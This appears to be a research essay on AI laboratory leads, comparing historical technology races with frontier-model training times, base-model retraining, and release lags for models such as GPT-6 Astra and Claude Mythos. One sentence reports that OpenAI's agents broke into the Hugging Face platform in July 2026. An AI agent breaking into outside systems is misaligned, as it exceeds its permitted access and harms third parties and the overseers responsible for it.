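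The delay between rivals came partly from the work of producing uranium and plutonium, as well as from the physics of the critical mass. A commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people give the physics too much credit for the bomb's suddenness, and that making enough of these materials was a large part of the technical progress. The Manhattan Project's budget supports this point. More than four-fifths of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 percent to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. Another commenter objects to fitting patterns of technological advancement onto history at all.

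This is why espionage helped the Soviet Union less than its fame suggests. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it. But the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that the spies saved one to two years, so the lag would have been five or six years without them. Soviet troops also found more than a hundred tonnes of uranium in occupied Germany, and Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later said that this had saved about a year. Soviet physicists were clearly capable of designing a bomb themselves, since their own design, tested in 1951, was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful.

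Britain's experience supports the same conclusion. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a great deal about the bomb's design, but Britain was poorer and had to build its own plants. It did not test its first bomb until 1952.

Much of the Soviet lag came from starting late. The programme was small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to order an all-out effort. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, while the United States had taken about three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union was therefore about a year slower, even with stolen designs and the knowledge that a bomb would work. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the test came the next month.

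The effect of the jump also depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons abruptly increased the damage one aircraft could do, but Grace found that they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed around 100,000 people. In that sense, the large air force the United States already had was a slightly weaker version of a nuclear weapon.

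A country with half a critical mass has no bomb, whereas a rival with half the chips can train a weaker model that works. That should make a gap as large as the one in 1945 less likely in AI. But the United States could not build bombs quickly. It had only about ten in 1946 and roughly 200 when the Soviet Union tested its first. A laboratory can have a whole workforce of copies of its model within days, so it could use its advantage at full scale for much more of its lead, whether that lasted four years or a few months.

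### The Wright brothers' three years

The Wright brothers' lead lasted for years, although they had no critical mass to help them. Lemley says that their aeroplane didn't work very well and that others quickly surpassed it. He is right that they drew heavily on other people's work. In 1899 they asked the Smithsonian Institution for everything it had on flight, and by then most designers had accepted the basic layout of fixed wings, a body and a tail. The brothers' own contribution was a method of control, in which they twisted the wings to bank the aeroplane and turned the rudder at the same time to keep it stable.

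Judging by the dates, the Wrights deserve more credit than Lemley gives them. Their longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. They flew a full circle in September 1904 and stayed up for about 39 minutes in October 1905. In Europe, Alberto Santos-Dumont made the first short powered flight in October 1906. Henri Farman flew a full circle in January 1908 and first flew for more than 40 minutes that autumn. The Europeans were thus nearly three years behind the Wrights in making a powered flight, a little over three in flying a circle and about three in staying up for roughly 40 minutes.

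The French were that far behind even though they knew something about the Wrights' work. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had advised the brothers, described their gliders to a French audience in 1903. He didn't convey how important the controls were, and many French enthusiasts later doubted that the Wrights had flown at all. The French also saw little need for such controls. They thought of an aeroplane as a kind of car that a pilot would steer along a flat path, so they worked on engines and stability first.

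The Wright brothers did not extend their lead after October 1905. They stopped flying for two and a half years because they feared that competitors would copy the design before the brothers had a signed contract, and they had no buyers during that time. A three-year lead in a machine they could barely sell brought them little money, which fits Christiano's view that the first version of a technology is usually weak.

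The Wrights' secrecy ended in August 1908, when Wilbur flew near Le Mans. Léon Delagrange, a leading French pilot, admitted that the French were beaten. But they had now seen how an aeroplane should turn, and they had good engines and far more people working on the problem. Louis Blériot flew across the Channel in July 1909. A month later, at the first international air meeting, held at Reims, Farman won the prize for distance and the American Glenn Curtiss won the prize for speed. The Wrights had lost their technical lead within about a year of the demonstration.

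The Wrights tried to keep their advantage through the courts. Curtiss controlled his aeroplanes with ailerons, movable parts of the wing, and the Wrights won judgments that their patent covered these too. Lemley says the suits held back better aircraft in the United States for more than a decade, until the First World War, when the government made the companies license their patents to each other. The patent slowed the Wrights' American competitors without improving the Wrights' own aeroplanes, and it did not slow the French makers, who kept improving theirs.

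### Sudden jumps in past technologies

A leader's margin over its rivals is different from an invention's margin over the previous trend. AI Impacts studied the second by extending past trends, such as the height of the tallest building, and looking for discontinuities. According to Discover, its researchers offered between $50 and $500 for good historical examples and investigated many of the suggestions.

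The study found ten events that each clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the fission bomb and the first intercontinental missile. Five more clearly advanced a measure by between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best estimate of the earlier trend, but those trends were too noisy or too short for the advances to be remarkable.

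Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one of the large jumps. Grace treats that figure as an upper limit because the researchers chose trends that looked discontinuous. When AI Impacts earlier listed arguments about AGI, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and called them rare. After the larger study, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had supposed, but still not very common.

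The study gives very different odds for AI depending on whether one counts years or records. Each trend had about 0.001 large jumps a year, which gives a 1 percent chance in a decade. But 1.4 percent of new data points were large jumps. If laboratories set a new record on some measure 50 times in a decade, and each record has a 1.4 percent chance of being a large jump, the chance of at least one is

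1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 51 percent.

Both numbers are probably too high for an ordinary technology because of how AI Impacts chose its trends. The second is also shaky because successive records aren't independent. Still, a field that takes fifty steps in a decade has more chances to jump than a field that takes one, so the yearly rate is a poor guide to a fast-moving field.

AI Impacts found that product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of 4.6 jumps of all sizes per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other measures it examined. Features that were not the main point of a technology also jumped more than measures of its overall performance. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was bigger than anyone needed, and its owners lost money on it. Whitney's cotton gin was famous and useful, but American cotton production was growing about as fast before it as after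 it. Lemley's possible explanation is that planters were already using other gins and other mechanics were working on similar ideas.

These results support the view of Christiano, who focuses on economic value and expects it to grow more smoothly than any single skill. Progress on the study's two AI measures, chess and image recognition, was also fairly smooth. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks popular in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend.

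Four of the ten largest events concerned the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and they suggest how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wrights' first aeroplane flew at up to about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't cross at all until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so all that progress entered the record on one day. An AI system that cannot yet do a whole job without help may likewise improve for years with little effect on who does the job. When it can do the whole job, the change will look sudden to people who tracked only who did the job and not how the system was improving.

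How far ahead a ship appears also depends on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships had been growing at a steady or exponential rate. But the navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if that is the right trend to extend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The same choice of trend affects estimates of how far ahead an AI model is.

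Rivals can be close behind the leader even when a technology advances much faster than its past trend would predict, as they were in three earlier cases. Several teams had gathered in Newfoundland to compete for the *Daily Mail*'s prize for a transatlantic flight when John Alcock and Arthur Brown succeeded in June 1919. A British airship crossed in the other direction three weeks later. In early 1987 physicists in the United States discovered a material that conducted electricity without resistance at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, far above the previous record, and a group in Beijing announced a similar result within weeks. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, and the United States flew one over its full range 15 months later.

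Jumps also tend to come with faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace considers this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a laboratory that jumps ahead may be the first to enter a period of faster progress for everyone, and a lead of a few months would then matter more.

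### How much carries over to AI

The historical record is biased in ways that make rivals look closer than they were. Close finishes lead to lawsuits, which leave documents. Much of what Lemley knows about Bell and Gray comes from a case whose judgment fills a volume of Supreme Court reports. If Gray had started work on the telephone five years later, he would have had nothing to contest, and few people would know his name.

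Secrecy can hide both a rival and the size of its lead. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for two people to communicate in code without first sharing a secret key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invented the same method in 1977, and it became the basis of security on the internet. The British government did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997, so for twenty years a historian using public records would have missed his four-year lead. AI laboratories also keep their best work to themselves for a time, so the public record of their models may have similar gaps.

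Another bias makes leads look longer than they were. A rival who loses may give up, leaving no follower in the record for years. Shipowners had seen the *Great Eastern* fail, so no one built a larger ship for about forty years. That delay is almost no evidence of how soon a competitor could have built one.

Even accurate lags are hard to apply to AI, because technologies develop at different speeds. A three-year lead in aviation in 1905 is not comparable to a three-year lead in AI now. One way to adjust is to divide the lag by the time the leader took to develop the technology. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and Moderna's followed a week later, a lag of about 2 percent. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik about 26 months after it and the United States had announced plans for a satellite, and the American satellite followed about four months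 later, a lag of 15 percent. The Wrights' three-year lead was about half of the six years they had spent on flight, and the 49-month lead in fission bombs was 1.4 times as long as the Manhattan Project had taken to make one.

The vaccine makers finished close together because they started at the same time. Both knew within days what they had to make, had money and a promising method, and drew on the same earlier research into stabilising the virus's main protein. The Soviet Union had the will to build a bomb only after it had seen one, and the French did not know what their aeroplanes lacked until 1908. Today's AI laboratories look more like the vaccine makers, since they know roughly what to build and investors have already committed the money. A laboratory that finds a method nobody else is looking for could be in Carlson's position instead.

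A laboratory that needs a year to develop a better model would have a lead of about a week at the vaccine ratio and 17 months at the fission-bomb ratio.

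## How long does it take to train a better successor?

A laboratory starting from nothing would need well over a year to train a better model than today's best, because it would first have to build a cluster and find out what works. A laboratory that already has a cluster and a recent model can release a better one within a month or two. The established laboratory is faster because it works on several models at once and makes many successors by further training a model it already has.

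### The stages, and which of them overlap

To develop a model, researchers first test ideas in small experiments while other staff assemble enough chips for the full training run. The laboratory then pretrains the model by teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text and other data. This produces a base model. Reinforcement learning then improves the model's reasoning and its ability to carry out long tasks, and staff evaluate it before using it.

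Most of the computation used to develop a model goes to research rather than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computation for research and development with the cost of the final runs for their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

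OpenAI's final training runs for the whole year cost 9.6 percent of its annual spending on research computing, equivalent to 35 days' use of all its research computers. A laboratory that stopped its experiments in an emergency might therefore finish a run much sooner than usual, if it could divide the run among all its research chips.

Research can also take the most calendar time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in April 2026 that perhaps two years' worth of research was coming to fruition in the model OpenAI released that month as GPT-5.5 (Thompson 2026, *GPT-6*). OpenAI released about ten other models in those two years, so the research went on alongside their development.

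Building the cluster takes about as long. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site doubles every seven months. If that continues, a company that sets out today to match the largest existing site will finish with about a twelfth of the capacity of the largest site at that time.

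Laboratories avoid this delay by building the next cluster while they use the current one. The first racks of Nvidia's new chips reached OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in June 2025, more than a year before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Brockman called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that when Astra came out, there were already plans to bring 400,000 chips online for later models.

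Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest when it came out, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. On that trend, runs grow from about a month at the end of 2020 to a little over seven months for a model released in November 2026, and reach 8.6 months in May 2027. The November 2026 figure is extrapolated from a 2025 analysis, and laboratories now rarely publish their training times.

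Astra fits the trend if Thompson is right that OpenAI pretrained it from about January to July 2026. OpenAI has not confirmed those dates. In March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the world's best, and Thompson thinks he meant GPT-6. But AI Agent Knowledge Base's *GPT-5.5 'Spud'* (2026), a wiki page, reports that GPT-5.5 finished pretraining at the same site on 24 March. If Altman meant GPT-5.5, Astra's run may have started later and been shorter.

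Reinforcement learning can be very quick. Eight days of it steeply raised the mathematics scores of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, while DeepSeek reported spending a little under two months pretraining the base model. But reinforcement learning takes longer on longer tasks. When a model works through a long task and learns only whether it succeeded, the whole attempt yields at most one bit of information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

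More chips don't fully solve this problem. If a model writes a million tokens in each attempt, at 100 tokens a second, an attempt takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. Adjusting the parameters 500 times, each time after a fresh round of attempts, then takes 58 days. Extra chips allow more attempts in each round but don't make a round shorter. A laboratory can save time by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. The software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses why the longer attempts needed for harder tasks should slow AI progress, and observes that progress doesn't seem to have slowed much so far.

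Evaluation is harder to overlap with the other stages of development. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use it internally. Testers can examine unfinished versions during training, but they still have to check the final one.

A lab can start work on its next model before that check is finished. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), these were reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra, and the company restarted the large one on 28 August. Astra came out on 3 September, so OpenAI was training its successor before any customer had used it.

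The overlap between training runs matters more in a race than the full development time does. If a laboratory starts a six-month run every two months, it always has three in progress, and the most advanced is never more than two months from finishing. A rival working this way could follow a leader's new model within two months, but it would have to divide its chips among three runs.

### Why long runs lose races

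Training one model for years does not put a leader out of reach, and *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Epoch AI, explains why. It considers a developer who wants the best possible model by a set date and must decide when to start. Starting early leaves more time for training, but starting later lets the developer use better chips and algorithms.

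Suppose the developer has to fix its chips and algorithms when the run begins. Let g be the continuous yearly rate at which a month of training gains in effective compute through such improvements. A run of L years must start L years before the deadline, so its methods are less efficient than the latest ones by a factor of e^(gL). The effective compute it accumulates by the deadline is therefore proportional to

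L × e^(−gL).

The derivative of this expression is (1 − gL) × e^(−gL), which is zero when L = 1/g. A shorter run leaves useful training time unused, while a longer one trains for too long with outdated methods. If effective compute triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and the best length is 0.91 years, or 11 months. If it grows tenfold every year, g is about 2.3 and the best length is 5 months.

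In the original analysis, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years if only hardware improved, 1.2 years if algorithms also improved, and 6.5 months if budgets grew as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI added a case in which the developer can install new chips during the run but cannot change the algorithms. The best length in that case was 10.2 months.

Epoch AI used the same formula to calculate that it expects runs to stop lengthening at 8.6 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumed that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips improve by a factor of 1.35. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, which would reduce the figure to 8.0 months.

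For example, suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and two laboratories have equal clusters. Laboratory A starts today and trains for nine months with today's methods. Laboratory B spends four more months on research, then trains for five. B's methods are 10^(4/12), or 2.15, times as efficient, so its training is equivalent to 5 × 2.15 = 10.8 months with today's methods. Both laboratories finish on the same day, but B has about 20 percent more effective compute.

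That margin is small, equal to about a month of progress at this rate. Run length makes little difference near the optimum. In the same conditions, a three-month run achieves 88 percent of the best possible result and a nine-month run 83 percent, but a two-year run achieves only 13 percent. The formula is therefore good evidence against runs lasting several years, but it is little help in choosing between five months and eight.

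It also assumes that methods stay fixed. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers regularly save partly trained models and can resume training with better methods. If A and B could both adopt every improvement as soon as it appeared, A would accumulate 24 units and B only 18, because A started earlier. Real runs fall between the two cases. A developer can add chips or better data partway through, but usually has to start again to use a new network design.

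Another commenter compared the problem with the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and the company Celera entered in 1998 with a faster method. They announced their drafts together in June 2000. The public project caught up by changing its plans midway. The commenter said it had to switch to Celera's method, but it largely kept its own and sped it up.

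Developers may not consider this trade-off at all. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the formula against past runs and includes a reply from Epoch AI. Epoch AI accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of around a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

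The formula also limits how far behind a well-equipped follower can be. Suppose the follower has the same cluster but starts only when the leader finishes a run of length L. Its methods are e^(gL) times as efficient as the leader's were at the start of that run, so it can match the leader's model in L × e^(−gL) years. This is at most 1/(eg) years for any L. The follower therefore needs at most about four months if effective compute triples every year, and less than two months if it grows tenfold. With half the chips, it needs up to twice as long. These figures cover only computing time and assume that the follower has learned or rediscovered every improvement made since the leader began.

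### Retraining when AI does the research

If AI begins to speed up AI research, g rises and the best training run gets shorter. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Training time might slow this down, because a better algorithm is of limited use until someone has trained a model with it. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he offered as a rough research note.

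Davidson's median estimate is that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or above ten. To double the overall pace, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. This raises the number of doublings from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. The extra doubling makes a much bigger difference in a more explosive scenario, where it raises the number from one to two.

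He also built a simple numerical model in which a laboratory has just spent 100 days training AI that can do all its research. The laboratory then splits the same computing power equally between looking for better algorithms and retraining the AI. In most of the cases he tried, software efficiency at first doubles in a little over a month, roughly ten times faster than in 2025. The AI still improves slowly at first, because the new training is small compared with the original 100 days. After 60 days, its effective compute has grown by only 60 percent.

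The table gives the number of months until capability in the model becomes infinite. Real progress would reach some limit earlier.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining needed | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the duration of an explosion when the first run took 100 days and doubles it when the run took 30. The effect is much larger than the 20 percent in the simpler calculation, which assumes that laboratories will have shortened their runs as progress sped up. In the numerical model, runs still take three months when full automation arrives. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already shrunk to a month or less.

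The formula for run length suggests that laboratories would shorten their runs. If software doubles in efficiency every month, 1/g is only 44 days, and a laboratory that kept training for 100 days would do worse than one that started later. But a sudden breakthrough might leave laboratories no time to adjust. Retraining would therefore slow progress most in the most abrupt scenarios, which gives rivals more time in the cases where a leader seems most likely to pull far ahead.

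Davidson's main caveat is that some improvements don't require retraining from scratch. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can take effect immediately, and fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, takes far less time than pretraining. He left these improvements out of the retraining model and thinks they could allow a very fast takeoff on their own. OpenAI's recent releases show that a laboratory can do a lot with an old base model.

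### New base models and further training

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* that the company had trained no other base model from scratch between those two. If so, OpenAI spent nearly 14 months releasing models it had made by further training older ones.

| OpenAI model | Release | Days since the previous row | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
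| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | | New |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 | Older |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 | Older |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 | Older |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 | Older |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | Older |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | Older |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | New |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 | Probably new |
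| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 | Not disclosed |

Astra was probably another new base model, since it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model partly to large investments in pretraining. It followed GPT-5.5 by only 133 days, less than a third of the previous gap between new base models.

Other companies disclose less. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts Anthropic's Mythos, revealed in April 2026, in the same class of new, larger models as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's more recent models are harder to classify. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has knowledge up to June 2026. Anthropic must therefore have trained it on new data within about five months of its release, but it could have added those data to an older base model. Mythos 5.2,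 released the same day, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so counting releases would include the same training twice.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and the first Gemini 4 model about eleven months later. The new number suggests a new base model, though Google could use a new number without one. DeepSeek, which publishes more about its training, was still building on a base model from December 2024 when it released V3.2 a year later.

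Counts of releases therefore exaggerate how often laboratories train from scratch. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted the flagship models of seven laboratories and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), which also includes smaller models, counted 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta between January and 18 November 2026. The AI researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that companies release variants every week or two, like software patches, by changing the reinforcement learning or letting a model reason for longer.

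The journalist Mark Sullivan tried to separate the two kinds of release in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026). Sullivan found that Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days from July to late September, while OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. The time between completely new flagships hardly changed at either company during the year. Nine months is a short period for judging this, since each company can have released only a few such models.

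Laboratories also tend to release models at around the same time. In November 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI released new models in the same week, and Anthropic followed the next Monday with Claude Opus 4.5, according to Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 145*. GPT-5.5 came out one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A year after the first cluster, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days. Rivals could hardly have trained new models in response within a week, so each must have had one nearly ready. But we can't tell from the release dates who finished training first. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that laboratories time their releases to protect market share and influence investors.

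The pretraining runs of OpenAI's two new base models, GPT-5.5 and Astra, may have overlapped. If GPT-5.5 finished pretraining in late March 2026 and Astra finished in July, Astra's run either lasted about four months at most or began before GPT-5.5's run ended.

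## How long does a finished model stay inside the laboratory?

Release dates don't show which laboratory finished training first, because a laboratory may use a model for months before releasing it. Three delays separate a trained model from its full effect on the world. The review lag lasts from the end of training until staff can use the model in their ordinary work. The release lag lasts from then until outsiders can use it. The adoption lag lasts from release until most of the people and companies that could benefit are using it.

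The release lag matters most for a lead in research. While it lasts, the laboratory's researchers can build the next model with the help of an assistant that no rival has. All three delays matter for the economy, and the adoption lag is probably the longest. A laboratory that reviewed its models quickly and released them late could get well ahead in research while economic statistics barely moved.

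### Two forecasts

In a 2021 debate with Christiano about takeoff, Yudkowsky predicted that the decisive AI would be a research prototype. He expected it to be much more advanced than anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. Christiano expected the delay to shrink in stages. He wrote that current AI was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast to deploy, but AI in between would take an intermediate time.

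Yudkowsky again blamed regulation, bureaucracy and slow customers for much of the delay. He said flawless machine translation could arrive years before AGI without removing all the barriers to trading and hiring across borders, because some of them aren't about language.

That reply is about the adoption lag, while his forecast about prototypes is mainly about the release lag, so both men could be partly right. Laboratories might release models sooner and sooner while customers remain slow to change how they work.

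### Release lags since GPT-4

The table measures release lags from the earliest date on which a model was known to be usable inside its laboratory.

| Model | Usable inside the laboratory | Outside access | Release lag | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023, paying users | About 7 months | Release date firm; internal use inferred from the end of training |
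| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected partners | 42 days | Both firm |
| Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale | 24 February 2026 for the class | 9 June 2026, general use | 105 days for the class | Release date firm; Fable 5's own internal date unpublished |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, selected organisations | At least 33 days | Release date firm; internal date inferred |
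| OpenAI's mathematics model | By 1 September 2026 | None by 6 October 2026 | At least 35 days | Internal use on 1 September firm; first use unknown |

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. The company spent the following months testing and adjusting the model. Some of the public unknowingly used it before its official release, through the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft had opened the chatbot to some users five weeks before the release, and revealed on release day that it ran on GPT-4.

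Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. This was the first such review it had required before widespread internal use. In April it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic said its policy on catastrophic risks had not required this restriction.

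Anthropic did not later put the same model on general sale. In June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of what it calls a new model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to trusted partners. The 105 days in the table therefore measure how long the public waited for a model of that class, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it. They don't measure how long Anthropic held one particular model.

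The dates for Astra are less complete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirms the release on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying users "in the coming days". Willison's *1st August 2026* (2026), published 33 days before the release, links to OpenAI's announcement that an internal version of Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI must have started that work before announcing it, so the true release lag was longer than 33 days.

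OpenAI was already using a more capable model by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set an internal model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. A week later OpenAI announced a proof and called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". There are questions about what part outside mathematicians' unpublished research played, but they don't affect the dates.

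OpenAI also said that the model was still training, so its review lag was negative. Staff had put around 10,000 copies to work for 88 hours before training ended. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years for one copy running continuously.

If GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is a version of the mathematics model, the release lag was at least 77 days.

Anthropic's more recent models may have waited longer. METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased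 when METR published its report on 5 November, at least 97 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which may be one of the three, on 9 November.

These lags are shorter than GPT-4's, as Christiano's forecast would suggest, though with so few models the pattern could easily be chance. Yudkowsky was right that the best prototype would be ahead of anything on sale. So far it has been ahead by months, and the laboratories could choose to sell it. Its lead in ability is harder to judge, because the description of OpenAI's mathematics model comes from OpenAI itself.

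The cost of the delay to outsiders depends on how fast models are improving. If a laboratory's effective compute grows tenfold a year, then in 105 days it grows by a factor of

10^(105/365) ≈ 1.9.

A laboratory that always released its models 105 days after finishing them would sell models with about half the effective compute of those its own staff were using. That gap is smaller than the factor of 3.5 between Christiano's two rivals, but it comes on top of any lead the laboratory already has.

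### Why hold a model back, and why release it?

Safety work explains much of the delay for Mythos Preview and Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and planned to give the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first. Such restrictions can last long after release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations could use the newest Mythos model in mid-November, more than seven months after the first partners got access. Governments can also interrupt access. Anthropic temporarily suspended Mythos 5 because of export controls and restored it to some American organisations once the US government approved.

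A large model may also be too expensive to offer to everyone at first. deeplearning.ai's *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's price at launch as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Five months later, Fable 5.2 cost 20 percent less, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model generates text up to 30 percent faster than the previous version. This suggests that the cost of running such models fell, though a company may cut prices for other reasons, such as competition.

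Secrecy is another reason to delay a release, because once a model is on sale, rivals can study it and train their own models on its answers. Laboratories also guard what they know about how their models improve. METR had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called the details commercially sensitive and said publishing them might give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

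Using a model internally can also give a laboratory an advantage in research. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes a passage of Anthropic's system card saying that staff came to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human involvement than with earlier models. But they may have gained less from it than they thought. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of large research gains from the model "have not held up".

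A laboratory may keep this advantage even after releasing the model. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted Anthropic as saying that safeguards invisible to the user would make Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop leading language models. Anthropic's own researchers could use the model without those safeguards, so competitors who bought access got a weaker research assistant.

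The main reason to release a model is money. If rivals will take six months to match a new model, a laboratory that holds it back for the first three loses half the time in which it can charge the most, and customers who leave for a competitor may not return. Revenue pays for the next cluster. Users also show the company where the model fails, and researchers may prefer to work where the public can see the results.

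A laboratory can get some of these benefits without releasing the model. OpenAI said it disclosed the mathematics model because it was important to inform the world about the pace of progress. The proof also advertised OpenAI to investors and recruits without giving competitors access to the model.

### What outsiders get wrong

Comparing release dates gives the right lead only if both laboratories have the same release lag. Otherwise,

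apparent lead = true lead + follower's release lag − leader's release lag.

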